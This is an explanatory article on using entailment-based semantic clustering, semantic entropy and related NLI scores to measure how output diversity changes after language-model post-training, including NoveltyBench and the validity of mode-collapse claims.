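# Entailment-based semantic clustering as a measure of output diversity after post-training

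## What the cluster count is supposed to show

Entailment-based semantic clustering counts how many different answers a language model gives to one question. Researchers give the model the same prompt several times, use a second, smaller model to group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the groups to get the cluster count. To study diversity, they compare the count for a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the count for the assistant that developers make from it by further training, called post-training. The assistant's count is often lower, and many researchers read a low count as mode collapse, which means that a model's answers are concentrated on far fewer distinct answers than in a stated reference. An early complaint of this kind, which prompted *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, was that ChatGPT could not produce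 more than a handful of jokes.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions with many good answers, includes the prompt "List a capital city in Africa". The answers in this table are fictitious.

| Draw | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nairobi | Nairobi. |
| 2 | Cairo | One capital city in Africa is Nairobi. |
| 3 | Accra | Nairobi is a capital city in Africa. |
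| 4 | Lagos | Sure! Nairobi. |
| 5 | Nairobi | Cairo. |
| 6 | Dakar | A capital city in Africa is Nairobi. |
| 7 | Tunis | One African capital is Nairobi. |
| 8 | Cairo | Nairobi is one. |
| 9 | Lusaka | The city of Nairobi is an African capital. |
| 10 | Nairobi | One capital is Cairo. |

The base model's answers form seven groups, and the post-trained model's form two, with eight answers for Nairobi and two for Cairo. Part of the lost variety was an error, because Lagos is not a capital. The post-trained model also worded all ten of its answers differently, while the base model produced only seven different strings. A reader who has only the two counts will probably conclude that post-training collapsed the model onto Nairobi, but these details fit that conclusion less well.

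Liu (2026) draws the same inference on a larger scale in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the post-trained version. Liu took the rise in this single-cluster rate as confirmation that alignment training causes the loss of variety.

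### Sampling, post-training and entailment

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The temperature *T* controls how random the draw is by making the probability of token *i* proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At *T* = 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and lower values favor the most likely tokens. Temperature can affect comparisons between models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled every model at 0.6 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to keep the comparison even, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0.

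Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and continues with preference optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. Some recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

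There is a simple reason to expect preference optimization to narrow a model. As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective is

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*)),

where *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β grows as the penalty for leaving the base model weakens. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. The better-rewarded one ends up ahead by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 148 to 1 at β = 5. Some of this is the point of the exercise, since developers want good behavior to be reliable and bad behavior rare. The same pressure, as Dierking and colleagues note, also pushes down legitimate alternatives.

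Counting distinct answers requires a test for whether two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as having the same meaning when each entails the other. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would also accept B. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" entail each other. Each answer has to be compared together with its question, because the single word "Paris" is not a claim on its own. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, labels each pair in both directions, and a grouping procedure turns the labels into clusters. Kuhn and colleagues built this method to detect uncertainty in a model's factual answers, and measuring output diversity after post-training is a second use.

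### Three kinds of variety

"Diversity" can mean variety of wording, variety of meaning among answers to one prompt, or variety across prompts. The first two can change in opposite directions, as in the table. Karouzos and colleagues found this in a post-trained version of the open model Olmo 3. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

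In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured per-input and across-input diversity separately. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For across-input diversity, they took one output per input and scored the pool of 500. Compared with SFT, RLHF substantially lowered per-input diversity, but it lowered across-input diversity only on some of their measures. The two kinds of diversity can differ completely. A model might tell the same story each time it gets a certain prompt but a new one for every new prompt, or it might vary its plots freely but give every heroine the same name. The cluster count measures per-input diversity, even when researchers average it over a thousand prompts.

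Ordinary quality scores don't detect any of this because they are computed one answer at a time. Every answer in the right-hand column of the table is correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the general case, in which reward improves and each output scores well while the distribution of outputs narrows.

### Collapse relative to what?

Finding two clusters in ten answers doesn't by itself show mode collapse, because the right number of clusters depends on the prompt. A question about the capital of France should produce only one. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) define mode collapse relative to a target population. They compute the probability that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, for example by landing in the same cluster, and divide the model's probability by the target population's. A ratio above 1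 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion. Both occurred on programming problems, where their four models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 relative to human solutions.

If we treat the shares in the table as true probabilities, two answers from the post-trained model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the base model match with probability 0.18, a ratio of about 3.8. If the reference is instead an even draw from fifty capitals, where the probability is 0.02, the ratio is 34 for the post-trained model and 9 for the base model, so the base model has also collapsed relative to that reference.

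The choice of reference needs a defense. A base model is convenient because it shares its architecture and pretraining data with the assistant made from it, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares such pairs for this reason. But a base model also makes mistakes that an assistant should not reproduce. People are the obvious alternative. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that Zhang and colleagues print, while eight people named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues point out that this reference is also open to dispute, because one person asked five times would probably name the same car each time.

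In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models fifty times for a metaphor about time, and the answers crowded around "time is a river". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, do not contest this finding, but they object that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Without a matched set of human answers, they argue, the result could reflect either a collapse in diversity or faithful imitation of how people write. Jiang and colleagues report how similar random pairs are across the whole pool of answers, but the current text of their paper describes that figure as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

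### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result. It is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Both terms come from fields such as psychology and education, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied them to computational systems in *Measurement and Fairness*.

The table shows that a measure can be reliable without being valid. Anyone who counts the distinct strings in the table will get seven for the base model and ten for the post-trained one, yet the base model's outputs vary more in meaning. Using more prompts and samples reduces random error but does not remove a systematic error like this one.

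*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in holding that validation concerns the inferences people draw from a score, not the test itself. The same clusters could support a claim about uncertainty on trivia questions but fail to support one about variety in short stories. Little of this validation has been done for diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nobody has validated an instrument for semantic homogeneity at the scale and on the kinds of prompt that researchers now make claims about.

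### The inference in five premises

The step from "the cluster count fell" to "post-training caused mode collapse" relies on five premises.

1. Mutual entailment is the right sense of "same answer". The reply "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" entails the reply "Nairobi", but the bare name does not entail the added fact, so a strict rule opens a new cluster for what most users would call the same answer. Zhang and colleagues use functional equivalence instead: two answers are the same if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other. Two stories with identical plots and different character names then count once, although neither entails the other.

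2. The NLI model detects mutual entailment. Such classifiers learn mostly from short texts, and assistants often write long ones. Kirk and colleagues, who used an NLI model to score diversity without forming clusters, gave it single sentences from the outputs to stay closer to its training data.

3. The grouping rule and threshold do not decide the result. Answer A may match B, and B may match C, while A and C do not match, and then the number of groups depends on the rule. Cut-offs matter as well. On the full TruthfulQA set, Liu found a single-cluster rate of 40% when grouping one post-trained model's answers by word overlap and 79% when grouping the same answers by embeddings. Neither method uses entailment, but the gap shows how much can hang on the choice.

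4. A small sample represents the model's distribution. An answer with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten draws about 60% of the time. A count of two is therefore compatible with a long tail of rarer answers.

5. Nothing but narrowing explains the fall. If post-training had only taught the model that Lagos is not a capital, the count in the table would have dropped from seven to six with the correct answers as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues separate the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among the right ones, and find that the split depends on the task.

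Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend separating arguments about a concept from arguments about the instrument that measures it. Premise 1 is about the concept, premises 2 to 4 are about the instrument, and premise 5 can be false even when the count is correct.

### What depends on the answer

A real collapse in output diversity is a serious problem for people who want one assistant to serve users with different values. Dierking and colleagues warn that preference optimization can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority view. When they trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, the models favored that side by default and became harder to steer toward the other side on request. A cluster count on neutral prompts can provide evidence about the default but not about how easily the model can be steered.

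In creative work, the concern is the effect across many users. Jiang and colleagues classified open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and found that 58% asked for creative content and about 15% for brainstorming. If everyone who asks gets the same idea, each person may be satisfied, but their writing as a whole becomes more uniform. The argument here depends mostly on premise 1, since a writer has no use for ten versions of one plot.

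Repeated sampling also depends on variety. On hard problems in mathematics or programming, developers often sample many attempts from a model in the hope that one succeeds, and an attempt that repeats an earlier one does not improve the chance of success. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where a new answer would have been most useful.

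A drop in the cluster count affects uncertainty estimates most directly. Kuhn and colleagues designed the clusters to compute semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution of answers over meaning clusters. It is high when the answers are spread over many clusters and zero when they all fall in one. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore gets the same score as one that repeats a right answer. On the single-cluster questions in Liu's data, methods of this kind separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. If the answers to those questions really do share one meaning, drawing a few more samples will do little, and developers need some other signal, such as the model's token probabilities. If a loose grouping rule merged answers with different meanings, a finer rule may recover the signal.

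## How entailment clustering works

Kuhn and colleagues mostly sampled ten answers per question from OPT, a family of base models. They took the questions from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a set of questions about passages the model can read. A program then grouped the answers to each question by meaning.

### Joining a cluster or opening a new one

The first answer starts the first cluster. The program then compares each later answer, one at a time, with the first member of each existing cluster in turn. The answer joins the first cluster for which the NLI model labels the pair "entailment" in both directions. If no cluster matches, the answer starts a new one.

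In the table of African capitals, the post-trained model's first answer, "Nairobi.", starts a cluster, and the next three answers join it. "Cairo." doesn't match "Nairobi.", so it starts a second cluster. The last answer, "One capital is Cairo.", doesn't match the first cluster but matches the second. If the program stops at the first match, this column takes 10 comparisons, or 20 runs of the NLI model. The base model's column takes 25 comparisons because the program has to compare each new capital with every earlier one. Ten answers with ten different meanings would take 45 comparisons.

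Comparing each answer only with the first member of each cluster saves time, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can then depend on the order of the answers.

Their NLI model was DeBERTa-large, trained on a public collection of labelled sentence pairs. They checked it against 300 hand-labelled samples from each dataset, and it correctly classified whether answers had the same meaning 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-labelled cases. In comparisons between models, the clusters may therefore be less accurate for whichever model writes less coherently.

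### A language model as the judge

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, kept the clustering procedure but, for most of their experiments, replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. They gave it the question and two candidate answers, and asked it whether the first answer semantically entails the second, using one of the three usual labels. They chose GPT-3.5 because its labels agreed well with those of human raters and it helped to detect errors. They also moved from base models to assistants (versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) and from short phrases to full sentences.

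Even with a better judge, it can be unclear which answers should count as the same. One model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one draw and "1 October 1998" in two others. The clustering separated the year from the full date, which made the entropy falsely high. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the distinction was probably irrelevant to this question.

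They loosened the rule for one task, checking the facts in biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They went back to DeBERTa for this task. It missed some entailments that the larger models caught, so they let two answers share a cluster if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "Nairobi" and "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" would match.

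Some later work drops pairwise comparison. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, gives GPT-5-mini all the answers to a question at once and has it sort them by clinical meaning. The clusters no longer depend on a first member, but without an explicit test of entailment, what counts as "same" depends on the prompt and the model.

### A tool for catching wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues want to use semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain the intuition with a model asked repeatedly for the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer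 gives Paris every time, while one that hasn't might give Naples, Rome and Berlin.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Over 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. The number of clusters alone also helps detect wrong answers. In Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA data, questions the model got right had 1.89 clusters on average, and questions it got wrong had 3.89. The cluster count reached an AUROC of 0.79 there, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the count scored 0.66 and semantic entropy scored 0.77.

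None of this shows that the count measures diversity. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the questions. Suppose the judge split each of an assistant's meanings in two because the assistant writes longer answers, but clustered the base model's answers correctly. The assistant's counts would all double without changing its AUROC, but the comparison between the two models would be badly wrong. Kuhn and colleagues advise care when comparing very different models and contexts.

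The questions also differ in whether they have one right answer. On trivia that does, a spread of answers usually means that the model doesn't know. For a prompt like "Name a European city", Naples, Rome and Berlin are all good answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, restricted their experiments to question answering partly for this reason, noting that it is much less clear what uncertainty means for open-ended questions.

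Refusals need different treatment in error detection and in diversity measurement. In the biography task, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". That is sensible for detecting errors, but a measure of diversity should count repeated refusals as the same answer, which lowers the score.

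An error detector can also tolerate a rough grouping. *Calibrated?* points out that open-ended answers often allow several valid groupings and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. A diversity study can tolerate less roughness, because a different reasonable grouping can change the number it reports. Error detection remains a common use of these statistics. For example, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses semantic entropy and two scores from Lin and colleagues as inputs to a single confidence estimate.

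### Count, single-cluster rate and entropy

Suppose a model gives *n* answers to a prompt and the program sorts them into *K* clusters, with *n*ₖ answers in cluster *k*. The share of answers in that cluster is *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ/*n*. The main statistics are then:

- Cluster count: *K*
- Single-cluster rate: (number of prompts with *K* = 1) / (number of prompts)
- Semantic entropy without answer probabilities: *H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ
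- Effective number of clusters: exp(*H*)

With the natural logarithm, the unit of entropy is the nat. The effective number is the number of equally common meanings that would have the same entropy. If ten answers to the African capitals prompt consist of six for Nairobi, three for Cairo and one for Accra, the count is 3 and the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats.

The effective number is exp(0.90), or about 2.45, which is below 3 because the clusters are uneven in size. Other ways of dividing ten answers show where the statistics differ.

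| Cluster sizes | Cluster count | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 2.45 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 2.97 |

The count ignores cluster sizes, so it is the same for the last three rows. A stray answer adds as much to the count as a common one, so 8, 1, 1 has a higher count than 5, 5 but lower entropy. If post-training turned a 4, 3, 3 split into 8, 1, 1, the model would have become much more predictable without any change in the count.

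The single-cluster rate discards even more information. A model that went from nine clusters per prompt to two would still have a rate of zero, and a prompt isn't counted if even one answer in ten falls outside the main cluster. The rate is also only as reliable as the method used to group the answers. The rise that Liu reports for Qwen3-14B comes from grouping answers by shared pairs of adjacent characters, not by entailment.

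Entropy reflects the sizes of the clusters, but like the count and the single-cluster rate, it ignores their content. A 6, 3, 1 split has the same entropy whether the answers are three capitals or two capitals and a refusal, and the entropy stays the same if post-training replaces all three answers with three others. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) explains that both the count and this entropy tend to be too low in small samples.

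### Using the model's own probabilities

A researcher who has the model's probability for each answer can weight the clusters by probability instead of counting their members. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of three answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted separately, the three answers have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the first two gives clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

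In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so the formula uses the sampled ones. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities *P*(*s* | *x*) of the sampled answers *s* in each cluster *C*ₖ and rescale the totals to sum to 1:

*P*ₖ = Σ over *s* in *C*ₖ of *P*(*s* | *x*) / Σ over all sampled *s* of *P*(*s* | *x*)

*H* = −Σₖ *P*ₖ ln *P*ₖ

They use length-normalized probabilities, which keep long answers from looking improbable merely because they contain more tokens.

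The 2023 paper used a different estimate, −(1/*K*) Σₖ ln *P*ₖ, which gives every cluster the same weight. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, object that this formula would be right only if one could sample meanings directly, whereas a language model produces strings. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the old formula gives 1.34 nats, which is more than the maximum possible entropy for three clusters, ln 3, or 1.10. Results from the two papers therefore should not be compared directly. The corrected formula also detected errors better in Aichberger and colleagues' experiments.

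Probability weighting can underestimate the share of an answer that the model words in many ways. For example, a model might name Nairobi 60% of the time, spread over thirty wordings with a probability of 0.02 each. It names Cairo 30% of the time in three wordings and Accra 10% of the time in one, each with a probability of 0.10. Ten draws might produce six different Nairobi wordings, all three for Cairo and the one for Accra. With unnormalized probabilities, the formula gives Nairobi 0.12 out of a total of 0.52, or 23%, and Cairo 58%, because it leaves out the twenty-four Nairobi wordings that were not drawn. Counting the draws for each answer gives the correct shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Since post-training can change how many ways a model words the same answer, a probability-weighted entropy could change even if the share of each answer stayed the same.

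Farquhar and colleagues introduced discrete semantic entropy, which uses each cluster's share of the answers, because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time. It detected errors about as well as the probability-weighted version. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models that researchers can access only through a company's interface.

### A count without hard boundaries

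All the statistics so far need a yes-or-no decision for each pair of answers. Lin and colleagues argue that sameness of meaning comes in degrees. A model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might answer "Olympia" or "Greece", which overlap in meaning but are not equivalent. They therefore built a continuous version of the cluster count from the NLI model's probabilities.

Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the probability that answer *i* entails answer *j*. The two directions are averaged into a similarity *w*ᵢⱼ = (*a*ᵢⱼ + *a*ⱼᵢ)/2, and these similarities form a matrix *W*. A diagonal matrix *D* holds the sum of each row of *W*. The continuous count is then

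*L* = I − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2)

*U* = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

where I is the identity matrix and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of *L*, which is known as the normalized graph Laplacian. If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1 and the answers form clean clusters, *L* has one eigenvalue of 0 for each cluster and all its other eigenvalues are 1. The sum *U* then equals the cluster count. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains each term as a measure of how close one group of answers comes to being fully disconnected from the rest.

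For two answers with similarity *w*, where each fully entails itself, the sum simplifies to 2/(1 + *w*). It is 1 when the answers match (*w* = 1), 2 when they have nothing in common (*w* = 0) and about 1.33 when the NLI model's scores give *w* = 0.5.

This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but makes the result depend on small probabilities that a cut-off would ignore. In the 6, 3, 1 example, suppose that similarity is 1 between answers in the same cluster and 0.1 between answers in different clusters. Any sensible clustering rule would still find three clusters, but the continuous count falls to 2.27. McCabe and colleagues list this as a defect, because a sample with three meanings cannot come from a model that has fewer than three. In comparisons across training stages, *U* can therefore fall because the NLI model rates answers with different meanings as slightly more similar.

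Lin and colleagues' ordinary cluster count also differs from the original because they merge two answers when entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even if "neutral" is the most probable label. For example, if the probabilities in both directions were 0.2 for entailment, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, the two answers would share a cluster under their rule but not under Kuhn and colleagues'.

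### The NLI diversity score

Another statistic uses the same labels without forming clusters. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) measure how varied a chatbot's possible replies to a conversation are. Their NLI model labels every pair of replies in both directions, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) labels for *n* replies. Each contradiction scores +1, each neutral label 0 and each entailment −1, and the sum is the NLI diversity score. In their example, three replies to a complaint about hand-me-down clothes produce two contradictions, three neutral labels and one entailment, for a score of 1.

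The original score ranks contradiction above neutrality because its designers hypothesized that a varied set of replies includes opposing ways to respond. To test this, they defined Neutral NLI Diversity, which gives a neutral label +1, the same as a contradiction. It was much worse than the original score at distinguishing replies that people had written to be varied in content from replies written to be repetitive. A third version, Confidence NLI Diversity, replaces the full point with the NLI model's probability for the label it chose, so a contradiction with probability 0.6 adds 0.6 and an entailment with probability 0.9 subtracts 0.9.

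Karouzos and colleagues use a further variant:

1 − mean[*P*(entailment) − *P*(contradiction)],

with the mean taken over pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the answers entail one another, 1 when they are all neutral and above 1 when contradiction outweighs entailment. Because it is an average, it does not grow with the number of answers as the original sum does. It also uses the probabilities of labels that the model did not choose. A pair with probabilities of 0.5 for neutral, 0.4 for contradiction and 0.1 for entailment adds nothing to the Confidence score but counts as 1.3 in this average.

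Papers use the name "NLI diversity" for these scores and sometimes for cluster-based measures too, although the two can give different results. Clustering depends only on whether two answers entail each other, so it treats neutral and contradictory pairs alike, while the score distinguishes them. In the earlier 6, 3, 1 split, if the NLI model labels every pair correctly, 36 of the 90 labels are for pairs within a cluster and 54 are for pairs across clusters. If the prompt was to list an African capital, the answers "Nairobi" and "Cairo" can both be true, so the 54 labels are neutral and the score is −36. If the question was "What is the capital of Kenya?", the same answers contradict each other and the score is +18. The cluster count is 3 and the entropy is 0.90 in both cases.

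The two measures can move in opposite directions after post-training, with the count indicating more diversity and the score indicating less. Suppose a base model, asked ten times whether cities should ban cars, says only "yes" five times and "no" five times. The count is 2, and the score is 50 contradictions minus 40 entailments, or +10. After post-training, suppose the model takes no side and raises a different consideration in each of ten answers, none of which entails or contradicts another. The count rises to 10, and the score falls to 0.

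## What counts as the same answer, by type of prompt

The ten considerations about banning cars have a cluster count of 10, but a user may feel that four of them make much the same point. The first premise defines "same answer" as mutual entailment, and whether that is the right definition depends heavily on what the user asked for.

Under mutual entailment, "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" are the same answer, an example from *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026). Zhang and colleagues instead use functional equivalence, which depends on what a second answer would add for the user. Some researchers group answers by topical similarity, which is how close the texts are in subject and wording, and usually measure it with embeddings. McCabe and colleagues consider this approach limited because similarity is only a proxy for equivalence.

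Mutual entailment can, in principle, sort answers into separate groups, because if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, regardless of who is reading. Topical similarity comes in degrees and has no natural cut-off. Functional equivalence depends on the user and even on the order of reading. Someone who has read "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" gains nothing from "Nairobi", but someone who read "Nairobi" first might gain a little from the longer reply.

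### Six hard pairs

This table shows what each notion implies for six pairs of answers. A real classifier may label them differently.

| Two answers to one prompt | Mutual entailment | Functional equivalence | Topical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nairobi" and "Nairobi, the capital of Kenya" | Different | Same for most users | High |
| Two stories with one plot and different names | Different | Same | High |
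| Two proofs of one result | Probably the same | Different for a student | High |
| Two lists of ten tips with five in common | Different | Different, though half is repetition | High |
| A bare refusal and a refusal with a reason | Different | Same for most users | High |
| "Cities should ban cars" and "Cities should not ban cars" | Different | Different | High |

Topical similarity is high in every row, so it can't settle any of these cases. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how poorly it detects contradictions. They had a model change only the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The average cosine similarity between the true and false versions was 0.91.

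Mutual entailment handles contradictions well, but it is too strict about added detail. "Anna left the village" doesn't entail "Maria left the village", so ten retellings of one story with different names form ten clusters. Refusals have the same problem. "I can't help with that because I'm not a doctor" entails "I can't help with that", but not the other way round. If post-training taught a model to give varied reasons for refusing, the number of clusters would rise even though users got no more help. A refusal that also tells the user where to find help is an exception, because many users would want that information.

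Lists show a limit of any yes-or-no rule. Suppose a model writes ten lists of ten tips, and each list after the first repeats nine of the first list's tips and adds a new one. The lists contain 19 different tips, but no list entails another, so they form 10 clusters. Ten lists with nothing in common would contain 100 different tips and also form 10 clusters. For prompts like this, counting distinct items is more informative than clustering whole answers.

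Mutual entailment is too loose a test of whether two proofs are the same. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives two solutions to 2⁸ = 4ˣ. One rewrites 4 as 2² and compares exponents, while the other takes logarithms of both sides. Both arrive at *x* = 4. A reader who accepts one solution will accept the other's result and probably its steps too, so mutual entailment gives no clear reason to separate them, even though a student who got stuck on logarithms would find it useful to see both.

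Researchers sometimes merge such answers on purpose. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two answers to a math problem as equivalent if their final results match, whatever the reasoning. That makes sense for catching errors, but Jain and colleagues, who study variety, count solution strategies instead. Ten correct solutions that use two strategies would therefore count as one answer in the first study and two in the second.

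Researchers also disagree about what makes two answers functionally equivalent. Zhang and colleagues regard differences in style, tone and length as trivial, while Jain and colleagues list tone first among the creative elements that can make two pieces of writing different. A sad and a comic version of one story could therefore count as one answer or two, even among researchers who agree that usefulness to the reader is what matters.

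### NoveltyBench

Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts, covering random choices, factual questions with many right answers, creative writing and opinions. They selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The researchers trained a classifier because standard measures of text similarity diverged from their own judgments. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by hand according to whether the two answers would provide distinct value to a user, then trained a DeBERTa model on 1,000 pairs and tested it on the other 100. The main text reports an accuracy of 79% and an appendix reports 71%, but both give the same F1 score, a measure that balances false matches against missed ones, of 0.811. Even if 79% is right, a test on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

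The program groups answers with the procedure Kuhn and colleagues used for entailment, except that it compares each new answer with a random member of each cluster instead of the first. The benchmark's main statistic is the number of clusters among ten answers sampled at temperature 1.

The two kinds of cluster are easy to confuse because many NLI models, including the one Kuhn and colleagues used, also have the DeBERTa architecture. But the relation a classifier detects depends on its training labels, not its architecture, and the NoveltyBench model was trained on judgments about usefulness instead of entailment labels. Even if it and an NLI model both learned their tasks perfectly, they would classify the renamed story differently. A paper that reports only that it clustered answers with DeBERTa therefore omits the most important detail, which is what labels the model was trained on.

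Zhang and colleagues tested twenty models, most of them from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers in ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The highest count, 6.74, came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in its family. To check whether extra answers were worth having, the researchers also computed a utility score:

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) · Σᵢ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ · *n*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of answers, *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new cluster and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience *p*, set to 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer. If a model gives two different answers of quality 10 and then repeats itself eight times, its utility is about 4.0. Llama 3.2 1B had a higher count than Gemma 2 2B, which had 5.66, but its utility was only 2.81 compared with Gemma's 4.63, evidently because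 much of its variety was of little use.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later used the benchmark to study training. Its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave 5.28 distinct answers in ten. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only quality, it gave 2.08. This fall can't come from an entailment rule, because the classifier doesn't use one. When Li and colleagues multiplied the quality reward by a measure of how many other answers each answer differed from, the trained model gave 5.49. To compute this reward for longer texts, they retrained the classifier on the same labelled pairs, because the original could read only 512 tokens.

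An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard the definition is to apply. A user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and adds that no reasoning is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The model trained for diversity recommends Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, with a different justification each time. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers "meaningfully distinct" because the reasons differ, and mutual entailment would also separate them. But the second Bellroy answer adds very little for a user who didn't want reasons. If a diversity reward counts new reasons as new answers, a model can earn it by repeating a recommendation with a different justification.

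### What a low count means for each type of task

Jain and colleagues argue that the task determines whether variety is needed and what kind. They sort prompts into eight categories and define what counts as a meaningful difference in each. The last column of this table goes beyond their definitions and gives the most likely interpretations of a low count.

| Type of task | Example | What makes two answers different | What a low count may mean |
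|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing should | Success, or the same mistake every time |
| Many right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer | Narrowing, unless the lost answers were wrong |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die. | A different option | Failure to randomize |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method | Success if the clusters are results, narrowing if they are methods |
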